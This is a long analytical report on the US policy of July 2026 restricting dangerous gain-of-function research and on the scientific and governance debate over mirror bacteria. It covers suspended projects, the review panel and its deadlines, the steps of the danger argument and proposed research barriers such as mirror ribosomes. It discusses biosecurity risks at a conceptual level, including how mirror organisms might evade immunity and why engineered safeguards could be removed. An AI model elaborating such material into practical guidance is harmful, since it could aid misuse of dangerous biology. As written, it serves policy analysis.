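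But the panel is only partly separate from the federal funding agencies, which set it up, screen the proposals and make the final funding decision after receiving its recommendation. Britschgi notes that a reviewer fully independent of the funding departments would require an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would create independent federal review or ban funding for gain-of-function research. A Senate committee approved one proposal for an independent board by 11 votes to 2, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*.

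Some critics of gain-of-function research had asked for a policy much like this one. In September 2025 Ebright told Britschgi that the policy needed only a slightly clearer definition, a way to monitor research and the power to strip institutions of federal funds. He feared that the administration would restrict work in China and leave equally dangerous American work alone. The final policy covers work in both countries and includes the monitoring and funding penalties he wanted, but its definition is not much clearer.

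People on both sides worry that the policy is vague. Lipsitch, who has sought tighter controls for more than a decade, told Science that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The suspended tuberculosis and antibody projects are some evidence that it will have that effect, whether or not it was intended. Universities have good reason to drop a harmless project, since misclassifying it could bring a five-year funding ban and dropping it carries no penalty.

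The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy defines categories of research broadly and that shutting down this research would impede the country's response to infectious disease (quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to raise foreign standards but would rather invest in safer laboratories and training at home. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears about preparedness for future outbreaks.

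HHS's *Stopping high risk life sciences research* responds that the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The policy says it does not prohibit product development, but this gives less assurance about earlier research on how a virus evades a vaccine or resists a drug. Developers may need that research, and it can fall under the second or third outcome.

### Private money and computer models

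The ban applies only to federal funds. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions, including privately funded work, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder once a year, but the policy does not forbid the privately funded work. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although not doing so may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. A company that does not seek federal funding can therefore create a pathogen that no federal agency would pay for, unless some other law stops it. According to the policy, closing this gap will take legislation.

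Purely computational research is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Scientists may use software, including AI, to design a new form of a biological agent, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. This avoids stopping much ordinary modelling, and a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. However, the policy's definition of serious harm includes dangerous information, which could include a finished design. For now, OSTP is to convene a group that will monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

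### Work that is still waiting

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued with the policy, keeps the flagged projects on hold until the review panel and the agencies' guidance on applying the rules are in place. The general suspension then ends, and each project can go through review. As in 2014, the researchers are waiting for a procedure rather than for evidence about safety.

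The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the panel. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) counts from the release date, which puts the deadline at 26 October 2026. NIH's guidance was due within 120 days, in the second half of November, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days, which would move the deadline to January 2027. By 5 December no announcement of either had come to light.

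If neither is in place, the 40 projects have been on hold for about seventeen months, and several more that NIH suspended later are also on hold. They could also all reach a new panel at once, and its predecessor handled four cases in more than seven years. The 90-day target for each review is not binding.

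## What evidence could show mirror bacteria to be safe

The July 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes for which a project can lose federal funding, although nobody can yet create one. The scientists who oppose creating them think it is at least a decade away, so they are asking for evidence of safety before there is a mirror organism to test.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that making mirror bacteria became a leading contender. The group that later studied the dangers included people who had long hoped to make such bacteria. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist in the group, said the group had hoped to find "a fatal flaw in our logic" but could not, according to Stanford CISAC's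 *Health Policy Forum*.

In December 2024 members of the group published their analysis as the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, and 38 scientists summarised it in the journal *Science*. The summary, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argues that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

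A 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar produced a second version of the demand. Some participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The conference produced 27 entreaties. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each needed the support of only 10% of attendees, so the acceptance of the mirror life entreaty does not show that most attendees agreed with it.

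The entreaty seems to require stronger evidence than the article does. Evidence that mirror bacteria would be no worse than the most dangerous natural bacteria might rule out the article's "extraordinary dangers", but it would not rule out the entreaty's "severe risks". Neither text specifies what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was more specific, since it gave two conditions for ending the pause.

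Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised on gene editing, described this problem at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In 2015 the organisers of a gene-editing summit called for a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", which they did not define. Charo said that a moratorium without criteria for a decision is a veiled call for prohibition. Her criticism applies to the mirror texts too, but their reasoning is detailed enough for others to work out which findings would undermine it.

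### The argument for danger

A mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory would first have to find enough food. If immune systems then failed to stop it, it could infect people, animals and plants. If the viruses and predators that normally limit bacteria also failed to stop it, it could spread through soil and water, where it would keep infecting new hosts and might displace microbes that ecosystems need.

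| Step in the argument | Finding that would break it | Test that needs no mirror cell |
|---|---|---|
| It finds enough nutrients to grow | Natural environments starve or poison it | Grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, or on nutrients without handedness |
| Immune systems mostly fail to stop it | Enough defences work regardless of handedness | Expose cells, miniature tissues and animals to mirror molecules |
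| Viruses and predators mostly fail to limit it | Common predators eat it fast enough to keep it rare | Offer mirror molecules to predators and see what they can digest |
| It spreads and persists | It dies out wherever it arrives | Put the results of the other tests into ecological models |

The worst outcome requires all four steps, so evidence against any of them lowers its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an even chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance of all four is then 1 in 16. To bring that below the limit of 1 in 6.5 million used earlier, evidence about a single step would have to cut that step's probability to about 1 in 800,000. Cutting every step's probability to about 1 in 50 would have nearly the same effect and seems more attainable. But the four estimates would share assumptions about how handedness affects living things, so one error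 could undermine them all.

### Finding enough food

Researchers can test the first step unusually well by giving mirror food to a harmless species of ordinary bacteria. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* explains that electromagnetism, the force behind nearly all chemistry, is unchanged by mirror reflection. The ordinary bacteria should therefore grow on mirror food just as mirror bacteria would on ordinary food.

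Many nutrients have no handedness, so both mirror and ordinary bacteria could use them. Adamala and colleagues point out that *E. coli* and many other bacteria grow well on such nutrients alone. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026), who also co-wrote the technical report, add that *E. coli* can live on a suitable source of carbon at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre, and that soil, fresh water and animal tissues contain enough.

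It is less clear whether a mirror bacterium would grow fast enough to compete. One critic tested an ordinary soil bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, on mirror sugar and mirror amino acids. In slides published by the National Academies, the critic reports a "huge growth defect in a mirror environment", although this species is an extreme case. The critic also notes that few studies have measured how well bacteria compete in a mirror environment.

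Cooper and Sweere agree that mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, but reply that a population increases whenever births exceed deaths, so slow growth may be enough if little is killing the bacteria. For example, suppose an ordinary population in a pond grows by 100% a day and loses the same number to viruses, predators and other causes. A mirror population that grew by only 30% a day but lost 20% would still double in about a week. If it lost 40%, it would die out. Evidence that mirror bacteria grow slowly is therefore reassuring only together with an estimate of their death rate.

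Even if one species did poorly in a test, others would also remain untested. Some bacteria can already live on mirror glucose, and scientists have evolved *E. coli* in the laboratory to use mirror amino acids. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports discussion of these risks, told the workshop that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium might need only sunlight and inorganic nutrients.

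Toxicity could be a more general barrier. A mirror bacterium in soil would encounter dozens of natural substances that do not fit its chemistry, and some might poison it. Cooper and Sweere say this deserves more study, though the limited research so far suggests that molecules of the wrong handedness are toxic only at concentrations higher than those in nature. Researchers could test this further by exposing ordinary bacteria to mirror versions of common soil compounds. If the compounds proved toxic to many different species, this would be among the most reassuring results possible without making a mirror cell.

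### Getting past the immune system

Innate immunity, the immune system's first layer of defence, uses receptors that recognise molecules common to many microbes. Adaptive immunity, the second layer, develops a response to a particular invader. Immune cells cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps other cells produce matching antibodies. Both layers depend on molecules fitting together, so the handedness of those molecules matters. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which the body's enzymes cut up mirror proteins poorly and the proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

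Cooper and Sweere estimate how serious this would be by comparing it with inherited immune disorders. Some children lack a working version of MHC-II, the molecule that displays the protein pieces. Others lack proteins that relay signals from many of the innate receptors. Both groups suffer severe infections early in life, and at least 40% die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect a mirror infection to disable more defences than either disorder, but they accept that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that these children face natural microbes, which have evolved ways to invade the body that would mostly fail in mirror form.

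Critics think the 2024 warning gave too little weight to defences that do not depend on handedness. Many of the body's antimicrobial peptides work largely through their electric charge, and some antibodies bind a wide range of chemical shapes. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that immune cells called macrophages can swallow latex beads and asbestos without specific receptors, and that a swallowed mirror bacterium would still be vulnerable to reactive forms of oxygen. The two sides agree that such defences exist but disagree about how much protection they would give.

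How well the immune system would work against mirror bacteria depends partly on how its defences are connected. Suppose three defences each work at 10% of their usual strength. If they are successive stages of one process, such as cutting up a protein, loading the pieces and displaying them, the whole process works at 0.1% of its usual strength. If they are independent ways to kill a bacterium, and each kills 10% of the bacteria it meets, together they kill about 27%. Immunity includes both arrangements, so it is hard to predict the overall result from tests of single molecules.

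Some evidence comes from natural bacteria that contain mirror-type amino acids. The anthrax bacterium has a coating of D-glutamic acid, the mirror form of an amino acid used in proteins. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, describe an experimental vaccine that produced antibodies against this coating, and these antibodies helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but think that immune responses that require proteins to be properly cut up would probably fail. In a letter responding to the Science article, other scientists suggested that immune systems might recognise mirror glycans, the mirror forms of the carbohydrates that cover cell surfaces.

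In the National Academies proceedings, workshop participants raised several questions that researchers could study with mirror molecules, including how quickly the immune system would respond and how repeated exposure would change the response. They suggested testing an agreed set of mirror components in animals or organoids, which are miniature tissues grown in a laboratory. Nobody has yet tested whether the body could make antibodies against the proteins on a mirror cell's surface.

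Unlike the feeding experiments, these tests cannot use the same symmetry. Researchers would have to put an ordinary bacterium into a mirror mouse, which is even further from being possible than a mirror bacterium. Mirror molecules also do not multiply, so an immune response that clears a fixed dose in three weeks might be far too slow for a growing infection. A good result in mice would not show whether mirror bacteria are safe for insects or plants.

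The critic also argues in the slides that natural pathogens rely on toxins and other tools that interact with the host's molecules, and that these would mostly not work in mirror form. The critic suggests that the most likely threat is a mirror version of certain hospital bacteria, which cause disease by forming films on surfaces, and questions whether that would be a catastrophe. Cooper and Sweere accept the point about toxins but reply that bacteria often enter the body through small breaches in the skin, gut or lungs. If the immune system did not remove mirror bacteria, they could harm the host just by growing to high numbers.

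### Whether drugs would help

Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria because they have no handedness or come as a mixture of both forms. Cooper and Sweere name fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, two widely used groups. Chemists might also make mirror versions of other antibiotics. These could be needed, because *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics bind less strongly to mirror targets.

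The available studies provide only part of the evidence needed to show that mirror bacteria are safe. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* combines work on antibiotics and on how immune systems recognise mirror peptides. A reviewer complained that parts of its discussion relied on hypothetical scenarios rather than "robust experimental evidence".

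Even a potent antibiotic might not cure a mirror infection, because antibiotics normally work alongside the immune system. People with severely weakened immunity can die of infections despite good drugs, and Cooper and Sweere fear that every patient with a mirror infection would be in that position. Researchers could test part of this claim by treating ordinary infections in animals whose immune systems lack the relevant defences. But an effective drug would protect only patients who could get it, and nobody could give antibiotics to all the wild animals and plants at risk.

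### Viruses, predators and competitors

The best-supported step is that bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria and are their most common cause of death, should be unable to take over mirror bacteria. A phage takes over a bacterium by making it read the phage's genes, and a mirror bacterium could not read ordinary genes even if a phage managed to attach to it. No critic disputes this in the arguments described here.

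The case is weaker for protists, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. The technical report acknowledges that they are "highly diverse" and that scientists do not fully understand how any of them finds and kills prey. Some follow chemical signals that depend on handedness, but the critic's slides note that others, such as ciliates, filter their food and are not very selective. Natural bacterial cell walls already contain both left- and right-handed amino acids, and protists have enzymes that can handle both.

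Defenders of the warning reply that predators could eat mirror bacteria without being able to live on them. When prey becomes common, predators normally multiply and bring its numbers down. According to another set of slides published by the National Academies, mirror prey would give predators too little nutrition to multiply in this way. That seems plausible, but it depends on how much of a mirror cell a protist can digest, which researchers could investigate by feeding protists mirror proteins and fats.

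Competition might limit mirror bacteria even if predators did not. Ordinary microbes can eat both nutrients without handedness and the ordinary sugars that mirror bacteria would struggle to use. Cooper and Sweere agree that this would put mirror bacteria at a disadvantage. To find out whether the disadvantage would be large enough to limit them, researchers could measure how ordinary bacteria fare in a mirror environment and compare that with the share of bacterial deaths that phages and protists now cause.

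### Spreading and persisting

The last step has the least direct evidence. Mirror molecules last longer in nature than ordinary ones. In one experiment that Cooper and Sweere cite, scientists could still read a piece of mirror DNA after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted about a day. But Cooper and Sweere point out that a living cell must also survive drying and changes in temperature, which have almost nothing to do with handedness.

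They expect many introductions of mirror bacteria to new places to fail, but worry that any population that did establish itself would be almost impossible to remove, so the danger would grow with each introduction. The technical report considers releasing mirror phages to attack the bacteria, but finds "little realistic prospect" that this would prevent large and irreversible harm, according to Hanks. One reason is that a specialised predator in a well-mixed population runs short of prey before it has killed them all.

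Ecological models could show which combinations of growth and death rates would let mirror bacteria spread, but their results would be only as reliable as those rates. Some of the background data are also missing, and workshop participants asked for basic surveys of the microbes and phages in soil, rivers and oceans. They also warned about survivorship bias, because scientists mostly study organisms that succeeded, while those that failed have disappeared or left only fossils. A model based on successful invaders could exaggerate how often a new organism takes hold.

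### Why engineered containment was not enough

*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a contained system that would not interact with other life. This incompatibility once made mirror life look safe. The 2024 warning, which Church signed, treats much of it as the source of the danger, because it would also keep other organisms from destroying mirror bacteria.

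Scientists at Asilomar allowed risky experiments to resume in weakened bacteria. The modern equivalent is synthetic auxotrophy, which makes a bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Several such dependencies could make bacteria that accidentally escape very unlikely to survive. If each of three dependencies failed independently in one cell in a million, all three would fail in only one cell in 10¹⁸.

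Adamala and colleagues still rejected biological containment as a basis for going ahead, mainly because it does not protect against deliberate misuse. They think that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, others could fairly easily remove its safeguards or repeat the work without them, however unlikely the safeguards were to fail by accident. The Asilomar participants had left misuse aside, which helps explain why they found containment more acceptable.

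Some workshop participants asked about other safeguards, such as basing the first mirror cell on an organism that lives only in extreme conditions. According to the warning, these have much the same problem, because genetic engineering could turn a slow, specialised mirror bacterium into a hardier one, and this should be easier than making the first mirror cell.

Secure laboratories would not solve the problem either. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of about 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Most were accidents, though some were deliberate, and the true number of incidents is probably higher. A laboratory with a good safety record might be acceptable for work on a disease that doctors can contain, but it is harder to accept when one escape could be permanent.

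### The experiment that needs the forbidden organism

The most direct test would be to put a mirror bacterium into soil, water and laboratory animals and see whether it survived. The rule forbids making one, and even if the experiment were allowed, it would be less decisive than it seems.

The bacterium killing the animals would be stronger evidence of danger than its dying out would be of safety. If it died out in all 300 habitats tested, the 3/n rule would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of similar habitats suit it, and one suitable habitat might be enough to make it dangerous. The test would also cover only one strain, before it had much time to evolve. Testing substitutes loses some information about how the steps interact, but even testing the real organism could not prove that every mirror bacterium was safe.

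The Large Hadron Collider's reviewers had better indirect evidence, because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times. The closest equivalent for mirror bacteria would be the discovery of natural mirror microbes. Imperiale and Casadevall raise this possibility, noting that scientists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes with current methods. They have no evidence that natural mirror life exists, and they find the technical report's arguments against its existence compelling. Finding it would suggest that the living world can cope with at least some mirror organisms. Even then, an engineered mirror *E. coli* might behave differently from species that had shared the Earth with ordinary life for billions of years.

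For now, substitute experiments seem more likely to show that a particular mirror strain would do badly than that all mirror strains would. The demand in the Science article covers all mirror organisms because making one kind would help others make the next. Compelling evidence would probably have to identify a general barrier, such as widespread toxicity or a defence that most animals and plants share and that works well regardless of handedness. The known candidates look too weak or too poorly studied to count.

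A clearer plan would make it easier to recognise such evidence. James Wagstaff, a participant in the National Academies workshop, called for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement among experts. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, by three organisers of another workshop, proposes "evidence gates", scientific milestones chosen in advance that would each trigger a new assessment. The gates would determine when a decision is due, but someone would still have to specify which results would count as reassuring.

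### Whether the warning is premature

The critic concludes in the slides that the probability of catastrophe is difficult to evaluate but "likely much lower than has been argued", and that much more research should come before anyone considers a moratorium. The National Academies proceedings record a similar concern that evidence for a threat assessment is lacking. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, also said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there is not enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be".

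Both sides admit ignorance but draw opposite conclusions from it because they choose different defaults. The critic thinks that scientists should demonstrate a danger before anyone restricts research. Adamala and colleagues think that anyone who wants to create a mirror organism should demonstrate its safety. More evidence could bring the two sides to agree.

One reason to wait is that waiting sacrifices relatively little at this stage. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium now, and most of the useful safety studies do not require one. The earlier argument for preserving options is strongest under these conditions. The critic worries that a halt would also stop work on diagnostics, medicines and agriculture. Adamala and colleagues reply that they want no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, although they would also bar some of the larger components needed to build a cell.

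Past alarms give some reason to be sceptical of the warning about mirror bacteria. Charo reminded the workshop that a 2016 threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments called it a technology to watch and eventually dropped it. Fears about recombinant DNA also faded. But researchers learned much of what reassured them by using these techniques, and they could make mistakes without risking a permanent change to the living world. If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, researchers might not get another chance after the first serious mistake.

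The people raising the alarm have also shaped much of the discussion. Eleven people who co-wrote the Science article form the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop. The fund also sponsored a session for immunologists in April 2026 (AAI, 2026). That does not make their reasoning wrong, and the workshop included people who disagreed. Some outside bodies also take the concern seriously. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety recognised the potential risks and supported further discussion, while seeing value in research on mirror molecules. Still, experiments designed with the critics would be more convincing than further reviews by the same people.

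The expected benefits also matter because they determine how much risk anyone should accept. Adamala and colleagues think the benefits of mirror bacteria are limited, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. If mirror cells offer almost nothing beyond what safer methods can provide, the B/L rule allows almost no risk, and it is hard to see what evidence would be enough. Imperiale and Casadevall reach a similar conclusion, but note that mirror proteins are difficult to produce on a large scale and that some scientists have proposed using mirror cells to make them. If chemists never found another way to make an important drug, the case for accepting some risk would be stronger.

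## Where mirror research has to stop and who enforces it

The dispute over mirror research is about the work between making mirror molecules, which almost nobody wants to stop, and making a mirror bacterium, which hardly anyone still argues for. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, calls mirror molecules "very useful and not very dangerous" and mirror bacteria the reverse. He thinks this makes the debate easier than it is for technologies whose useful form is also the dangerous one. But a mirror bacterium would consist of mirror molecules, so progress in making the molecules also brings the bacterium closer.

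Oehm says that making a mirror bacterium would take both ingredients and a recipe. The ingredients are mirror versions of everything a cell needs, and the recipe is a way to assemble a living cell from separate parts. Chemists work on the ingredients mainly to develop drugs, while biologists work on the recipe with ordinary molecules, mostly to understand how cells function. Neither group has finished, and most of these researchers have no interest in mirror bacteria.

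In their 2024 warning, Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told The Biologist that such a rule should be "completely uncontroversial" as a starting point. The ban is easy to accept because it affects only people with that goal. A laboratory could still make many parts of a mirror cell for drug research without violating the ban.

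### Five places to stop

In 2025, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues tried to define a better line in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*. The team of two synthetic biologists, a philosopher of science and two ethicists agrees that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but complains that the warning gave too little guidance about earlier steps. Scientists might think it allowed everything until making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, or that it forbade anything that could someday help. The second interpretation has no natural limit because "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

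One proposal would set a series of barriers for mirror research. Work would continue up to the first barrier and stop there while scientists and the public reassessed the risks and benefits. They could then keep that barrier or allow work to continue to the next one.

| What nobody may make | Main advantage of stopping there | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome, built from scratch | It is far from any danger | It blocks useful research that involves no mirror molecules |
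| A mirror ribosome | A violation would be obvious, and no mirror cell could live without one | It blocks a possible way to make mirror drugs |
| A cell wall or membrane around mirror machinery | There is no cell without an enclosure | It is so close to a mirror cell that work might not stop there |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | People readily understand the danger of uncontrolled growth | Scientists would have little reason to make a cell that cannot reproduce |
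| A mirror cell that can live outside tightly controlled conditions | It allows the most research | It depends on engineered containment |

The last option relies on the kind of safeguard that Adamala and colleagues rejected because someone else could remove it. Devaraj and colleagues suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step "for now", but do not insist on any one barrier.

In their view, a good barrier can't be crossed by accident, and people see a moral reason to respect it. Their model is the line in human gene editing between changing an existing patient's cells and making changes that descendants would inherit. They say this line has held for 50 years. That is too generous, because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted edited embryos in women. Alta Charo discussed his case at the workshop summarised by the National Academies. Everyone could see that he had crossed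 the line, and he went to prison for it, but only after the children had been born.

The proposal defines which work has to wait and when a decision is due, both of which the 2024 warning left vague. It does not set a standard of proof. Devaraj and colleagues want a body that reflects the wider public's values to make formal recommendations, but they do not specify what findings would justify moving a barrier or what should happen if the reassessment ends in disagreement.

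### Why the ribosome is the disputed step

A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. It contains more than 50 proteins, folded together with strands of RNA. According to Oehm, nobody has built one from scratch, in either natural or mirror-image form, that works efficiently enough to support a cell.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who co-wrote the 2024 warning, would draw the line at mirror ribosomes. She thinks the path from them to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas suggested the same limit at the National Academies workshop, even though he doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon and ranks them about 382nd among threats to humanity.

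The main opponent of this line is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, China. His group has been trying to make a highly simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and Zhu (2025) writes that it is still years from success. He argues that a living cell would be far harder to make, since it has hundreds to thousands of components, many of which scientists have not yet characterised. Researchers have isolated ordinary ribosomes for decades, but no laboratory has used them to produce all the essential parts of a cell in a test tube.

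This is good evidence that a mirror ribosome would not quickly lead to a mirror cell today. It will be less reassuring if biologists learn to build ordinary cells from parts. The same method should then work with mirror-image parts, and the ribosome would be one of the hardest parts to obtain.

A ban on mirror ribosomes would set back medicine, though how much is uncertain. Mirror drugs last longer in the body and tend to provoke a milder immune response, and Zhu says dozens of mirror drug candidates are already in development. All of them were made without a mirror ribosome. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics laboratory, states that current chemical methods can meet any medical need for mirror proteins and nucleic acids.

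Those methods seem slow for large proteins. Zhu's group spent nearly four years making a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. The ribosome he is building would make only short chains and small proteins of perhaps 300 amino acids, so its advantage would be speed. It could produce many different mirror peptides for researchers to screen, which he thinks would "drastically accelerate" drug discovery. A ban would therefore probably delay some drugs rather than prevent them.

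Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but he could accept them for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living organism or synthetic cell. That would move the line to the third barrier, which Devaraj and colleagues fear would be hard to defend once companies had invested in going further. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the Venter Institute, has a similar fear. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising to build mirror life that is "completely safe" because it is contained.

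Zhu instead proposes waiting until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts before deciding how to prevent harmful mirror organisms. He expects there will still be enough time, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. Meanwhile, research could produce better safeguards, such as mirror enzymes that detect and break down mirror organisms.

This plan would not stop any current work. It depends on governments agreeing on rules faster than scientists could adapt the recipe, and the United States alone needed more than three years to replace its 2014 funding pause with a policy. If mirror ribosomes already existed by then, less time would remain. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that adapting the rules as knowledge grows offers little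 protection, because there are few reliable early warning signs. Oehm also wants a line well short of the final step, because even a small violation of a line drawn at that step would leave the world at risk.

Zhu replies that it would have been premature to ban molecular cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin. The history of recombinant DNA only partly supports him. Scientists paused some cloning experiments in 1974, and companies still later used cloning to make insulin. But that pause lasted seven months, and nobody has proposed a definite condition for ending a ban on mirror ribosomes.

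### Funders, the United Nations and Britain

Public funders once paid for mirror research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that included Adamala and hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the grant, as quoted in The Biologist. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and a European programme also supported work on mirror biological systems. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects.

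Adamala and colleagues asked funders to announce that they would not support the creation of mirror bacteria. Several have done so, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which published its refusal in November 2025. Such a refusal needs no legislation and takes effect immediately, but it binds only the funder that makes it.

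In October 2025, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". The guidance tells applicants to consider the issue but does not rule out funding.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. When the recommendation was still a draft, Charo pointed out at the workshop that it had no enforcement mechanism. In a March 2026 brief, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of mirror life as "extraordinarily high". According to Hanks, the brief calls for a global forum to define "red lines", so the board left others to decide where research must stop.

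Two other ideas would apply to people who do not need a grant. Governments could ban mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention, although Charo noted that this treaty has limited means of assuring compliance. They could also bar companies from selling mirror DNA that resembles a whole genome, while allowing pieces with a few genes. This rule would be easier to enforce than one based on a researcher's goal, because a seller can check the length of an order.

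### The American footnote

The US policy of July 2026 makes the limit on mirror research more enforceable, because researchers who break the policy's rules can lose federal funding. The policy deals with mirror organisms in one short footnote to the first of its seven dangerous outcomes, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". The footnote adds, "This includes creation of mirror organisms."

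The footnote omits the exception that Adamala and colleagues made for compelling evidence of safety, so the funding ban has no stated condition under which it would be lifted.

Evidence could arguably still lift the ban. The footnote settles only the first condition for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, that the work aims at or substantially risks a listed outcome. It does not mention the second, that the work could have serious consequences for society. If experiments with mirror molecules revealed a chemical barrier that would stop any mirror bacterium from growing outside a laboratory, a researcher could argue that her project was unable to cause serious harm and fell outside the definition. She would need strong evidence, since the policy covers research that "could" have such consequences.

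It is unclear who would judge her evidence. The new independent panel reviews "potential" DGOF research, which must also have possible serious consequences. The stated aim of a project to create a mirror organism is an outcome the policy lists. The policy bars such a project if it could do serious harm. Otherwise, it is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research, and the panel does not need to review it. The funding agency might have to decide from the researcher's own attestation, though it would probably consult the panel anyway.

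The footnote can also be read as a settled judgment that mirror organisms are too dangerous to fund. Clemson University told its researchers in a notice that the DGOF definition "explicitly includes" creating them. On this reading, only a revision of the policy could lift the ban. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, so the first review is due by July 2030. The U.S. Government instructs reviewers to consider new risks and implementation problems. The instructions don't mention evidence that an old risk has shrunk, but nothing prevents reviewers from considering it. Even if the first reading is legally correct, officials would probably rather revise the policy than approve the first mirror organism because of something the footnote left out.

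Like the rest of the policy, the footnote does not forbid privately funded work. It also leaves most of the disputed research alone because it covers only organisms. A federally funded team can apparently still build a mirror ribosome for drug research. The American limit is therefore close to the final step, where Oehm advised against putting it. The policy does not define "mirror organism", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a cell that is only partly mirror or cannot reproduce. Charo warned the workshop about this kind of gap. Early bans on human cloning often defined cloning badly and covered laboratory work that nobody had meant to forbid.

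### How firm the stop is

The agreement not to create mirror bacteria has been easy to keep so far because nobody can make them and only a few projects had to change direction. By comparison, the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research halted 40 projects. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, thinks no one really believes, on present evidence, that anyone should make mirror life. But we can learn little from compliance so far about how people will behave once mirror bacteria become possible to make and someone expects to profit from them.

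For now, money is the main obstacle a funder can control. JCVI expects that making mirror bacteria would require significant investment over a decade or more, which few laboratories could find without a large backer. However, refusals work only if they are almost unanimous. If 20 possible backers each had a 95% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The UN brief warns that progress could also reduce the cost and enable more people to try. Charo added that conditions on federal grants have less effect as federal funding shrinks.

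Reputation also provides some protection. Devaraj and colleagues think most scientists do not want their peers to regard them as rogues. This probably works best in a field that agrees on the danger, and scientists do not fully agree about mirror life.

Accounts also differ on whether any laboratory still wants to make a mirror cell. The 2024 warning expresses the belief that no one is now pursuing one, and BBC Science Focus reports no known group doing so, but Kalra and colleagues write that "some laboratories have articulated the goal" of building a viable mirror cell. These statements may be compatible, because a laboratory can state a goal and later drop it, as the American team did.

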